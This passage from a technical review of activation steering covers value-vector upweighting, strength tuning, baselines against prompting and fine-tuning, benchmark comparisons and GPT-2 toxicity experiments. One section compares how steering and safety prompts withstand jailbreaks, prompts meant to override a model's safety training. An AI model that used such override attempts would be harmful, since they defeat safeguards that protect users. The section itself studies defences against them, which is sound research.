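The gate-only version that Häon and colleagues tried puts the hook on `gate_proj` instead. The strength then passes through the activation function, and the layer multiplies the result by the linear part. Fixing the gate at 10 gives a coefficient of about 3 if the linear part is 0.3, and about −3 if it is −0.3. The two versions differ even more when the strength is negative. Fixing the coefficient at −10 subtracts ten times the value vector, but fixing the gate at −10 almost switches the neuron off, because Swish and GELU both turn −10 into nearly zero.

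The gate-only version is also the one where a model's activation function matters. *Llama 2* (2023) confirms that OpenVLA's underlying model uses SwiGLU, although Häon and colleagues describe it as using GEGLU. Their description does fit π0-FAST, whose language model comes from Google's Gemma family. GELU, the function used in GEGLU, and Swish, the one used in SwiGLU, are practically identical at a gate value of 10, but at 1 GELU gives 0.84 and Swish gives 0.73.

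### Comparing the push with the residual stream

A better guide than α to the size of an intervention is how much it changes the residual stream. For the chosen vectors $S$ in one layer, the combined push is

$$d = \sum_{i \in S} (\alpha - m_i)\,v_i,$$

and its relative size is $r = \|d\| / \|x\|$, the length of the push divided by the length of the residual stream vector.

The length of $d$ depends on how well the vectors line up. If there are $n$ terms of equal length $\ell$, and every pair has cosine similarity $\rho$ (1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles), then

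$$\|d\| = \ell\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose the residual stream has length 100 and we raise the coefficients of six value vectors, each of length 2, from about 0 to 10, so that each adds a term of length 20. If all six point the same way, their sum has length 120, longer than the residual stream itself. If each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5, the sum has length 92, and if the vectors are orthogonal, it has length 49. Six vectors that all promote "low" probably point in fairly similar directions, while six random ones mostly don't. At the same α, the themed group can therefore disturb the model nearly twice as much as the random group, regardless of what its words mean.

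If the push is at right angles to the residual stream, rescaling their sum to the stream's original length multiplies the original stream by $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, where $r$ is the push's length divided by the stream's. A push of 49 leaves 90% of the original stream, and a push of 120 leaves 64%.

When the chosen vectors are in several layers, as in π0-FAST, this calculation has to be done for each layer. The same α can also be more extreme in some layers than in others. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the average size of coefficients in the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rises from the early layers to the late ones, so fixing a coefficient at 10 is more extreme in an early layer.

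Geva and colleagues measured the normal range differently, by multiplying each coefficient's absolute value by the length of its value vector. The ten largest of these contributions typically made up around 5% of a layer's total, and over 10% in a few layers. If ten upweighted vectors make up half the total, the layer is far outside its usual range.

Another solution is to standardise the length of the push. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) scales a contrastive steering vector to length one before multiplying it by the strength, so the strength is the length of the push. It also warns that too much strength can make text less fluent or cause it to degenerate, and recommends clipping and separate scaling for each layer. Someone upweighting value vectors could similarly choose α for each layer so that the relative size $r$ is the same across layers.

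### Tuning on one set of inputs and testing on another

These calculations narrow the range of sensible strengths, but choosing one takes an experiment:

1. Split the inputs into a tuning set and a test set.
2. On the tuning set, run the model without steering, then with every combination of several strengths and several numbers of vectors.
3. For each combination, measure the target effect and the damage. For text, the damage could be the rise in perplexity on ordinary writing. For a robot, it could be the fall in completed tasks.
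4. Plot effect against damage and discard any combination that another one beats on both. Choose from the rest according to how much damage is acceptable.
5. Fix that choice and run it on the test set, without further changes.

The separate test set matters because the combination that scores best out of many is partly lucky, so its score on the tuning set tends to overstate how well it works.

Pan and colleagues followed much of this procedure in a pilot study. They split MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, into 70% for finding neurons, 10% for validation, which they used to choose layers, and 20% for the final test. For each subject, they ranked the neurons in each layer by average activation, then multiplied the coefficients of the top 100 by 1.5 and the next 400 by 1.2, one layer at a time. This improved accuracy on the validation questions in 21 of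 the 36 layers, by at most 1.17 percentage points.

On the test questions, amplifying neurons in all 21 of these layers raised accuracy from 31.56% to 32.92%, or about 33 more correct answers out of roughly 2,400. Amplifying neurons in all 36 layers lowered accuracy to 29.41%. The gains from single layers are not additive, and the harm from including the unhelpful layers outweighed the benefit of the helpful ones. Results also varied by subject, with chemistry up 5.29 points and philosophy down 4.95.

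These neurons were already active on the subject, so multiplying their activations was reasonable. Vectors chosen by the words they promote may be inactive, so the same multipliers don't apply to them. The advice to test layers separately is still useful, and it fits the OpenVLA results, where steering late layers moved the arm much more than steering early ones.

### Steering only when it is needed

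The basic method holds the coefficients at α for every token. An alternative is to steer only the tokens the model generates, so that it processes the prompt normally. A narrower option is to steer only the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its response.

Steering strength can also depend on the input. Ferrando, Suau and colleagues (2025) say in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* that most methods intervene equally on every input and make the model worse when no steering is needed. Their method computes a scaling factor from the context and steers strongly only when it detects unwanted behaviour. It works with existing steering methods because it changes when they act without changing the steering direction.

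Value vectors could also be steered conditionally, for example by fixing the coefficients of "safe" vectors at 3 when a user turns abusive and leaving them unchanged when the user asks for a recipe. This would require a detector for toxic text. Any toxic text it missed would go unsteered, and each false alarm would bring back the side effects of steering harmless text.

### Activation scaling

Other methods learn the coefficients from examples. An early one is activation scaling, which Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*. It multiplies the whole output $h$ of a component, such as a feed-forward layer, at each token position:

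$$\tilde h = h\,(1 + \beta a).$$

The number $a$ is learned separately for each layer and position, and $\beta$ controls the overall strength. At $\beta = 0$ nothing changes, and reversing the sign of $\beta$ reverses the intervention. Because a feed-forward output is a weighted sum, scaling it multiplies every coefficient in the layer by the same factor, so the method can increase a whole layer's contribution but cannot selectively upweight a "safe" vector within it.

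Stoehr and colleagues tested it on choices between two answers. In one task, the prompt falsely states that the capital of Germany is Paris and then asks for the capital. They trained the numbers to make the model answer "Berlin" at $\beta = 1$ and "Paris" at $\beta = -1$. Training also penalised changes to the probabilities of other tokens and kept most of the numbers close to zero.

For a 19-token prompt in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, scaling one output per layer takes 912 learned numbers. Learning a full steering vector at each of those points takes 1,459,200. But numbers tied to positions only work on prompts of the same length, so Stoehr and colleagues also tried computing $a$ from the activation itself:

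$$a = g \cdot \frac{h}{\|h\|}.$$

Here $g$ is a learned vector that is shared across positions, so the strength now depends on the input. They trained all three versions on the capitals task in the smallest GPT-2 and measured how far they fell short of switching the answer both ways. A score of zero means that the switch always worked:

| What the method learns | Training prompts | Test prompts | Different wording |
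|---|---|---|---|
| One number per position | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| One steering vector per position | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| A rule for computing the number | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

The rule did much better than fixed numbers on the training and test prompts. All three versions got much worse with different wording, so making the strength depend on the input did not solve generalisation. The tasks were small and artificial, and no model had more than 1.5 billion parameters.

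### Selective neuron amplification

*Selective Neuron Amplification* (Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora, 2026) uses a simpler rule, amplifying neurons only when the model's confidence is low. The method requires no training. It selects the neurons whose average activation increases most from neutral text to task examples, then multiplies their activations.

One experiment on GPT-2 Medium covered 12 tasks in maths, poetry, coding and logic. For each task, it tried every combination of the model's 24 layers, seven group sizes from 3 to 25 neurons, and 12 multipliers from 1.1 to 2.4, for a total of 24,192 runs. When the correct token started with a probability below 0.07, its probability rose by 27.85% on average and by up to 70.3%. When it started above 0.10, the rise was rarely more than 7%. The rank correlation between starting probability and improvement was −0.762.

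These percentages are relative to the starting probability, which was between 0.003 and 0.026 for maths. Even a 70.3% increase would only raise 0.026 to 0.044, so the model would still usually get the answer wrong.

Measuring relative gains also produces some of the negative correlation automatically. If an intervention multiplies a token's odds by 1.3, a probability of 0.01 rises by about 30%, but a probability of 0.4 rises by 16%. The gains for coding averaged 3.2%, so this effect doesn't explain the whole pattern. The tasks' subject may also contribute, since every maths task started with low confidence and every coding and logic task started with high confidence.

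Akhtar and colleagues also applied the method to 200 film reviews, using neurons specific to positive or negative sentiment. Among the 66 reviews where GPT-2 was least certain, accuracy rose from 34.8% to as much as 93.9%, or 39 more correct answers. Accuracy did not change for the 45 most certain reviews, seven of which the model got wrong. The paper does not explain how to choose which neurons to amplify when a review's sentiment is unknown. If the choice relied on the correct label, the test shows that amplification can change an uncertain answer, but not that it makes the model better at judging reviews.

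The paper's settings are also unclear. It gives the multipliers' range as 1.5 to 3 in one place and 1.1 to 2.4 in another, but the film reviews needed a multiplier of about 12. It describes 4,096 neurons per layer but places the hook at the feed-forward output, where the layer has already added the neurons' contributions together.

In one study, amplifying arithmetic neurons in layer 8 reduced poetry fluency by 8 to 12 percentage points, while amplifying poetry neurons in layer 21 did not noticeably affect arithmetic. Akhtar and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of the layers, because a change in layer 8 passes through every later layer, including layer 21. That explains how the early change can affect poetry, but the arithmetic answer also has to pass through layer 21, so order alone doesn't guarantee that a late change is harmless.

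### Query-adaptive neuron steering

After their pilot study, Pan and colleagues replaced the fixed multipliers with a small neural network that chooses one for every neuron and every question. It reads the coefficients at the last token of the prompt and outputs a number $g_i$ for each neuron. The multiplier is

$$c_i = 1 + \alpha\,\sigma(g_i),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which always gives a result between 0 and 1. (Here α limits the multiplier and is not a fixed coefficient.) The multiplier is always above 1, so the method can strengthen a neuron's contribution but never weaken or reverse it. Pan and colleagues set a "maximum modulation coefficient" of 1.7. If that refers to α, multipliers can reach 2.7, and if it refers to $c_i$, they stop at 1.7.

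The small network learns by trial and error while the language model stays frozen. Training makes four attempts at each question, each applying the network's multipliers to a random selection of neurons that are usually active on the subject. An attempt earns a reward for answering correctly and for scoring the correct answer clearly above the best wrong one, minus a penalty for strong multipliers. Training then favours the attempts that earned higher rewards than the others.

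The adaptive method improved accuracy on all three main benchmarks for all seven models tested, which had 3 to 32 billion parameters. The gains ranged from 1.07 to 6.94 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, the method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 44.20% to 48.53%, while fixed multipliers added only 0.45 points. Fine-tuning the model with a similar trial-and-error method reached practically the same accuracy, 48.33%.

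This is good evidence that using one strength for every input gives up a lot of performance. But the method is closer to fine-tuning than to upweighting hand-selected vectors. For Qwen3-8B, the small network has about 50 million parameters, and it needs thousands of questions with known answers. Nobody selects the neurons by the words they promote, so the multipliers don't come with a readable explanation. The tests also measured correct answers, which are easier to reward than a quality like caution.

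Pan and colleagues also trained the network on MMLU-Pro alone and applied it to seven other benchmarks. All seven models improved on SuperGPQA, another set of knowledge questions. Four of the seven models got worse on LiveBench, which includes coding and data analysis.

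## Choosing baselines: random vectors, prompts, fine-tuning and other steering methods

Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and found that this gained about as much as their adaptive method. Experiments with hand-picked value vectors need similar comparisons. Without them, someone who upweights "safe" vectors and gets less toxic text cannot tell whether other vectors, a prompt or a little fine-tuning would have done the same.

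### No intervention

The most basic baseline is the unsteered model on the same inputs. Its score is the starting point and limits how much any method could gain. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Xu et al., 2025) tested several ways of making the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B safer. The unsteered model already responded safely to 97.41% of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, so a perfect method could add only 2.59 percentage points. It responded safely to 70.37% of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, which left much more room for the methods to differ.

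Unsteered runs also show how much results vary by chance. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, had a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model summarise news articles. Without steering, the sentiment of its summaries averaged −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a spread of about 0.5. If that spread is a standard deviation, a difference of 0.2 between two summaries could easily be chance, but the average of 250 summaries has a standard error of about 0.03 ($0.5/\sqrt{250}$), so a shift of 0.2 in the average would be clear.

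### Random vectors

Adding a large vector in any direction disrupts a model's output, and the disrupted text can still score well. When Wang and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B towards unsafe answers, the share of safe responses fell as low as 16.6%, but it rose to 100% at the strongest settings because the model repeated harmless tokens instead of answering. Someone who tested only those settings might have concluded that the vector made the model safe.

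A random-vector control upweights random value vectors instead of "safe" ones. If toxicity falls as much, the words that the "safe" vectors promote don't explain the result.

A fair comparison replaces each themed vector with one random vector from the same layer, and scales the random group so that both groups change the residual stream by the same amount. In the earlier example, the themed vectors pointed in fairly similar directions and the random ones did not, so the random group would need a strength of about 19 to match the themed group at 10.

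But raising the strength moves each random coefficient further outside its normal range, which creates a new mismatch. Another option is a group with a clear but irrelevant theme, such as food and drink. Its vectors also point in similar directions, so a similar strength gives a similar push. If "food" vectors slow a robot arm as much as "slow" vectors do, the slowdown probably comes from a general disturbance to the model.

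A single random group is not enough, because it may happen to include a relevant vector or an unusually disruptive one. Suppose an experimenter tests $n$ random groups, and $b$ of them have at least as large an effect as the chosen group. If the chosen group were no different from the random ones, the probability of it ranking this high would be

$$p = \frac{b+1}{n+1}.$$

With three random groups, $p$ cannot fall below 0.25, even if the chosen group beats them all. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19.

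Contrastive vectors need a different kind of random control because their direction comes from labelled examples. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) randomly split the training examples into two groups, ignoring whether they expressed the concept, and computed the difference between the groups' averages as usual.

Beating random vectors is a weak test, because it shows only that the choice of vectors matters, not that the choice was good. Geva and colleagues ran a more demanding test when they compared hand-picked vectors with automatically selected ones, since they intended both groups to reduce toxicity.

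### Prompts

In a prompting baseline, researchers ask the model for the same behaviour in words, which tests whether changing its internals is necessary. The result depends on the prompt's wording. In Wang and colleagues' jailbreak test, a hand-written safety prompt raised the share of safe responses to 78.74%, and an automatically generated one to 75.56%. On the toxic-text prompts, the automatically generated safety prompt did slightly better.

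The prompt should get as much tuning as the steering. Häon and colleagues tried six strengths and two group sizes on OpenVLA, or 12 combinations. To match that, a researcher would try about 12 prompt wordings, such as "move slowly" and "take your time", on the same tuning inputs and keep the best one for the test.

A prompt baseline also needs a model that follows instructions. On the toxic-text prompts, Wang and colleagues' hand-written prompt lowered the share of safe responses from 57.63% to 53.96% in the base version of Gemma-2-9B, which has no instruction tuning. If a steering method beats a prompt on such a model, or on GPT-2, that is little evidence that it would do so on a model that follows instructions. Robot models may have a similar problem if their training instructions rarely included words like "slowly".

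Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, make the opposite complaint, that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers trained the model to follow instructions. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a vector represents, since a vector can have a real and specific effect that is weaker than a prompt's. But it doesn't help someone deciding how to control a model, who can benefit from that training by writing a prompt.

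### Fine-tuning

A fine-tuning baseline shows what trained weights can achieve. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$y = xW + \beta\,xAB^\top.$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ have only $r$ columns each, where $r$ is the rank of the correction, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, used a rank of 4. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that means training 32,768 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. They also varied $\beta$, which gives a LoRA baseline a range of strengths, as in steering.

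Fine-tuning results depend heavily on the training data. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) trained its fine-tuning baselines on 72 example responses per concept. Upweighting needs no examples, so matching a model trained on 72 would be useful, but matching one trained on 10,000 would be a much stronger result. A paper should state how many examples it used, where they came from and how much compute the training took. It could also fine-tune on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples to show how many fine-tuning needs to outperform upweighting.

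### Other steering methods

Even if upweighting hand-picked value vectors beats random vectors and a good prompt, other directions inside the model may work better. Comparing them with a contrastive vector shows whether a direction computed from examples is more effective. Comparing them with sparse-autoencoder features does the same for directions from a network trained to separate concepts. Each method needs its own strength tuning, because strength values aren't comparable across methods.

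These baselines are also easy to implement badly. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) studied 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, experts and people who love a particular place. To find a vector for a concept, they compared the model's activations on prompts with and without a prefix such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage". This requires choosing which token's activations to record.

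All the researchers' prompts ended with the same few formatting tokens, and steering success depended heavily on which of these tokens they recorded activations at. In Llama-3.1-8B, recording at one token let them steer 74.5% of the fears successfully, compared with 10.3% at another. For moods, the second token worked better, at 99.0% against 72.5%. Someone who used the wrong token could easily conclude that contrastive steering doesn't work.

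Davarmanesh and colleagues solved this by choosing, in each layer, the token that attended most to the prefix. This alone raised the share of concepts they could steer from 49.3% to 78.2%. Their full method reached about 95% and nearly doubled the number of successfully steered concepts across models of up to 70 billion parameters. These gains are relative to earlier steering methods, so they don't show that steering beats prompting. The prefixes used to find the vectors would be an obvious prompting baseline.

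### Comparing methods at equal damage

The effect of most steering methods grows with the steering strength until the model breaks down. Comparing two methods at their strongest settings therefore favours the one whose developers turned the strength up further. The numbers below are invented and describe two methods for making a model's replies calmer. The effect is the rise in calm replies, in percentage points, and the damage is the rise in perplexity on ordinary text.

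| Setting (invented data) | Upweighting: effect | Upweighting: damage | Contrastive vector: effect | Contrastive vector: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 8 | 5% | 20 | 5% |
| Medium | 25 | 20% | 42 | 20% |
| Strong | 60 | 70% | 48 | 30% |

When both methods raise perplexity by 20%, the contrastive vector scores 42 points and upweighting scores 25. The contrastive vector also scores higher at a 30% increase, where linear interpolation between upweighting's medium and strong settings gives about 32 points. Upweighting scores higher when each method is at its strongest setting, by 60 points to 48, but only at perplexity increases where nobody tested the contrastive vector.

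To make this comparison fair, the experimenter can set a limit on damage in advance and find the largest effect each method achieves within it. If $E_m(\alpha)$ is the effect of method $m$ at strength $\alpha$, and $D_m(\alpha)$ is its damage, the number to compare is

$$E_m^*(d) = \max_{\alpha:\,D_m(\alpha)\le d} E_m(\alpha),$$

where $d$ is the limit. Calculating this for every value of $d$ gives the whole trade-off curve. The curve is more informative because one method can be better at low damage and another at high damage.

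A prompt with one fixed wording is a single point on the same chart. Suppose asking for calm replies gives an effect of 30 points with 2% damage. This beats both weak settings and the medium setting of upweighting. Someone who needs more than 30 points and can accept the damage could still use the contrastive vector.

The choice of damage measure can also change how the methods rank. Perplexity may miss a loss of factual accuracy, and a method that preserves fluency could still make a model worse at mathematics. Yang, Jiang and colleagues combined measures of language quality, task ability, safety and reliability into one number, but the result depends on how much weight each measure gets.

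### What AxBench found

AxBench, the benchmark that Arad and colleagues used to test their filtered features, includes damage in its score. It tests two layers in each of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, Wu, Arora and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from published descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. The task is to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into responses to ordinary instructions.

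A language model gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($C$), how well it relates to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. A response that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" forever gets no credit for including the concept.

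Each concept had ten instructions. For the steering methods, the researchers tried 14 strengths, picked the best on five of the instructions and reported results on the other five. These are the main results, averaged over the two layers in each model:

| Method | How it works | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction for each concept | 0.71 | 1.07 |
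| LoReFT | Trains low-rank edits to the model's activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | Trains low-rank corrections to the weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction both to detect and to produce the concept | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Contrastive vector | Takes the difference between average activations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Uses the feature whose label is the concept | 0.16 | 0.17 |

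Five other steering methods scored lower on average. The full fine-tuning result covers only 20 concepts per layer, so it is less certain than the rest.

The lowest score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.17 means that at most 17% of the responses steered with a sparse autoencoder received any credit. The rest scored zero on the concept, the instruction or fluency. The features did badly even though the concepts came from their own labels. Wu, Arora and colleagues point out that automatic labels are often shallow, which partly explains the result. Choosing the features that best detected a concept in text did not help, which fits Arad and colleagues' finding that detecting a concept and producing it are different roles.

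Choosing among 14 steering strengths based on five responses is also noisy, and prompting doesn't require choosing a strength. This noise might explain a small gap, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between 0.17 and 1.07.

### Attempts to close the gap

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders. They labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball". If a feature was active mainly on posts with a certain tag, that tag became its label. They then steered the model by holding the feature's activation at a constant value. On topics from several sites, this method nearly matched LoRA's AxBench score for Gemma-2-9B but scored lower than prompting.

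The match with LoRA is weak evidence that steering works as well, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best pairs of features and labels in each set and took LoRA's score from the original benchmark, which used different and often more awkward concepts. Prompting also did better with the new labels, so LoRA might have too if they had retrained it. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for products.

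Wu, Yu and colleagues developed Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS) to improve the training of steering methods. RePS uses pairs of responses, one with a concept and one without. It trains an intervention to make the response with the concept more likely when steering towards the concept, and the other response more likely when steering away from it. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS substantially narrowed the gap with prompting but didn't close it.

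In the broadest comparison so far, Yang, Jiang and colleagues used their SteerScope tests to evaluate 23 methods on the same two Gemma-2 models. They plotted trade-off curves for the methods with an adjustable strength. Steering could express the target concepts more strongly than the best prompting baseline, but only with more side effects. One method, which learns a direction and varies its strength from token to token, raised concept expression in the 9B model by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average degradation of 0.12 on a normalised scale.

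None of these comparisons tested hand-picked value vectors. AxBench and RePS used learned directions, sparse-autoencoder features and trained adapters. Wang et al. built their vectors from sparse-autoencoder features, while Braun et al. and Davarmanesh et al. added vectors to the residual stream. The most similar method is AUSteer, in SteerScope, which steers selected individual components, but it chooses them by how well they distinguish between examples rather than by the words they promote.

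Value vectors would plausibly score closer to sparse autoencoders than to trained methods on AxBench, because value vectors and autoencoder features are both existing directions with readable labels. This is only a guess, since people usually upweight six or ten value vectors together, whereas AxBench steers with one feature per concept.

### Steering and prompting in summaries

Braun and colleagues compared contrastive vectors with prompts as ways to control the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries. They built each vector from 100 pairs of texts. They used 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, to summarise conversations, news and scientific papers.

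In the smallest Llama model, prompting for an optimistic summary raised the average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2. Prompting was better than steering at making summaries more complex. Neither method produced much toxicity at ordinary strengths.

Across the models, steering strengths above 2 substantially damaged output quality. The models first invented facts that fitted the requested sentiment, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with the steering direction. Prompting had almost no effect on quality. So the 0.79 shows that steering can shift the output further than that particular prompt, but it doesn't show that steering works better for the same loss of quality.

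Combining steering with a matching prompt worked best. In Gemma 3 12B, the combination moved sentiment to about 0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. Since damage grows with strength, adding a prompt can make steering less damaging as well as more effective.

Steering's advantage over prompting also disappeared in larger models, where the two were about equal. AxBench shows a similar trend: prompting's score rose from 0.71 to 1.07 between the 2B and 9B models, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Results from small models may therefore overstate how well steering would compete with prompting in the much larger models most people use today.

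### When prompts are ignored or overridden

In AxBench's tests, nothing in the input conflicts with including the concept. The case for steering over prompting is stronger when the input contains competing instructions, because a user can tell a model to disregard its safety prompt but cannot use text to remove a vector that the software adds to the residual stream.

Wang and colleagues' jailbreak test covered 48 kinds of attack, and steering clearly beat prompting:

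| Method, on instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B | Safe responses to jailbreaks | General knowledge (MMLU) | Maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 70.37% | 72.06% | 75.66% |
| Hand-written prompt | 78.74% | 71.07% | 74.83% |
| Contrastive vector | 91.48% | 70.77% | 75.21% |
| Steering Target Atoms | 95.78% | 70.27% | 71.65% |

Steering Target Atoms, the paper's own method, keeps only the sparse-autoencoder features that are stronger and more frequent in safe responses and combines them into one vector. It has the highest safety score, but its maths accuracy is 3.56 points below that of the ordinary contrastive vector, so the two might rank differently if both lowered maths accuracy by the same amount.

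The contrastive vector's advantage over the prompt is more convincing. The vector's rate of safe responses was 12.74 points higher, and the two methods' scores on general knowledge and maths differed by less than half a point, so they did nearly the same damage to the model's other abilities.

The prompt might have been a poor one, so Wang and colleagues also converted prompts into steering vectors by taking the difference between the model's activations with and without the prompt. These vectors did significantly better than the prompts they came from, which suggests that the method of delivering the request matters as well as its wording. Steering also increased the model's attention to the harmful question hidden in a jailbreak. This could explain why the model refused more often, but the researchers did not test this by altering attention directly.

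Adding up to 16 examples of safe or unsafe behaviour to the prompt moved the share of safe responses between 58.8% and 83.4%. Steering moved it between 16.6% and 100%, but fluency dropped sharply above a multiplier of about 5, so part of the apparent safety at the top of this range came from broken text. Steering was also less effective at controlling a power-seeking personality, so its success on jailbreaks may not extend to other behaviours.

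Wu, Yu and colleagues found further evidence for steering when they tried to stop models from mentioning a concept. Their trained interventions withstood jailbreaks that defeated a written instruction.

Upweighted value vectors should share some of this resistance, because a user's text can't change a coefficient that the software holds fixed. But it can still change every other coefficient in the model, and large enough changes in those could cancel the effect. Testing this would require running the same jailbreaks against hand-picked vectors and a good safety prompt, with both doing equal damage to the model's performance.

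## Reducing toxic text with ten value vectors

In 2022, Geva and colleagues tested upweighting on toxic language in GPT-2, a model from 2019. GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions, so it continues whatever text a user gives it. If the text is offensive, the continuation often is too.

Geva and colleagues reasoned that upweighting harmless vectors, instead of suppressing toxic ones, could crowd out toxic words. They based this on another of their findings, that GPT-2's feed-forward layers seemed to demote a word mainly by promoting others above it. When a layer moved a token to the top of the model's ranking, the layer's ten strongest vectors gave that token an average score of 1.3. When a token lost the top place, the average was only 0.1, which is close to neutral.

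### The experiment

Geva and colleagues used 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence fragments from the web. They used prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic continuations. GPT-2 continued each one with 20 tokens, and Perspective API rated the result for six kinds of toxicity. A score above 0.5 counted as toxic.

The researchers ran this test with the coefficients of the ten hand-picked vectors fixed at 3, and again with the ten vectors selected using Perspective API. They also tested two methods that change the output probabilities without changing the model's internals.

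One baseline was a word filter, which gives a score of minus infinity to any token that would complete a banned word. The other was self-debiasing, which Schick and colleagues introduced in 2021. It adds text to the prompt that encourages a toxic continuation and checks which words become more likely. These words are probably toxic, so the method lowers their probability in the real continuation. Self-debiasing needs no list of banned words, but it has to run the model on two versions of the prompt, while upweighting needs only one.

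The table shows the share of continuations that counted as toxic in each way, along with the model's perplexity:

| Method | Toxic | Severely toxic | Sexually explicit | Threat | Profanity | Identity attack | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.5% | 49.2% | 34.1% | 16.4% | 52.5% | 16.8% | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked vectors | 30.8% | 24.8% | 20.4% | 6.0% | 27.9% | 8.8% | 25.3 |
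| Ten classifier-picked vectors | 52.7% | 44.0% | 33.2% | 13.3% | 47.6% | 15.3% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 26.4% | 21.7% | 7.8% | 32.0% | 8.4% | 23.9 |
| Word filter | 46.9% | 32.4% | 21.9% | 16.3% | 32.3% | 14.7% | not reported |

If GPT-2 wrote one continuation per prompt, upweighting the hand-picked vectors would prevent about 340 toxic texts, far more than chance could explain. It also did better than self-debiasing on overall toxicity and profanity. On the other four measures, the two methods were within two percentage points of each other, a difference that could be due to chance. The word filter had almost no effect on threats, probably because threats can be made without banned words.

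The hand-picked vectors also raised perplexity the most, by 17%, compared with 10% for self-debiasing. Geva and colleagues call their increase relatively small, but it makes the comparison with self-debiasing less clear. If the drop in toxicity and the rise in perplexity were both proportional to the strength, lowering the strength until perplexity matched self-debiasing's 23.9 would leave about 42% of continuations toxic. Self-debiasing left 37.2% toxic, so it may be the better method at equal perplexity. Testing a few strengths other than 3 would have settled this.

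The vectors' layer numbers show that this experiment used the 24-layer GPT-2. The paper describes the ten vectors as 0.01% of the total, which is correct for that version. Ten vectors would be about 0.03% of the total in the 12-layer version.

### Missing controls

The classifier-picked vectors are the closest thing to a control group in this experiment. They raised perplexity over half as much as the hand-picked vectors did, but reduced toxicity only about a fifth as much. This is good evidence that the choice of vectors matters.

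However, the random group was a single draw of ten vectors, and the two groups may have differed in depth as well as theme. All the hand-picked vectors are in the upper half of the network, whereas a random draw from the whole model would include many from the lower half. Some of the difference could therefore come from the vectors' layers rather than their words. The matched random groups described in the previous section would have tested this.

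The evaluation also included no fine-tuning baseline and no test of other abilities, such as factual knowledge. Perplexity was the only check for damage, and it doesn't measure whether the steered continuations make sense or stay on topic.

Several of the ten vectors promote thanks and apologies, and a model that responds to an insult by repeating "thank you" would get an excellent toxicity score. A model also scores as well for changing the subject as for discussing it politely. Geva and colleagues advised against using the method in practice without further work, since it makes toxic language less likely but doesn't eliminate it.

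### Subtracting toxic vectors

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach, finding vectors that promote toxic words in the 24-layer GPT-2 and subtracting them.

They found these vectors with a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies the residual stream by a learned vector. They trained the probe to recognise toxic comments, using 90% of a set of 561,808 labelled comments, and it was 94% accurate on the rest. They then took the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe's vector. Some promote swear words, and others promote milder insults such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

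To steer the model, they subtracted a multiple of one vector $w$ from the residual stream $x$ in the last layer:

$$x' = x - \alpha w.$$

They tried this with the probe itself, with a single value vector, and with the main direction that the 128 vectors share. Upweighting changes the residual stream in the value vector's own layer, but this method changes it at the end of the network, so the layers in between cannot amplify or dampen the change.

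They compared the results with those of DPO fine-tuning. Each training pair contained two continuations of a Wikipedia sentence. GPT-2 generated the preferred one normally and the rejected one while a separate method pushed it towards toxicity. They made 24,576 pairs, but training levelled off after about 6,000.

For each vector, they chose an α that gave roughly the same perplexity as DPO. This makes it a comparison at equal damage, at least by that measure:

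| Method | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract one value vector | 0.305 | 23.30 |
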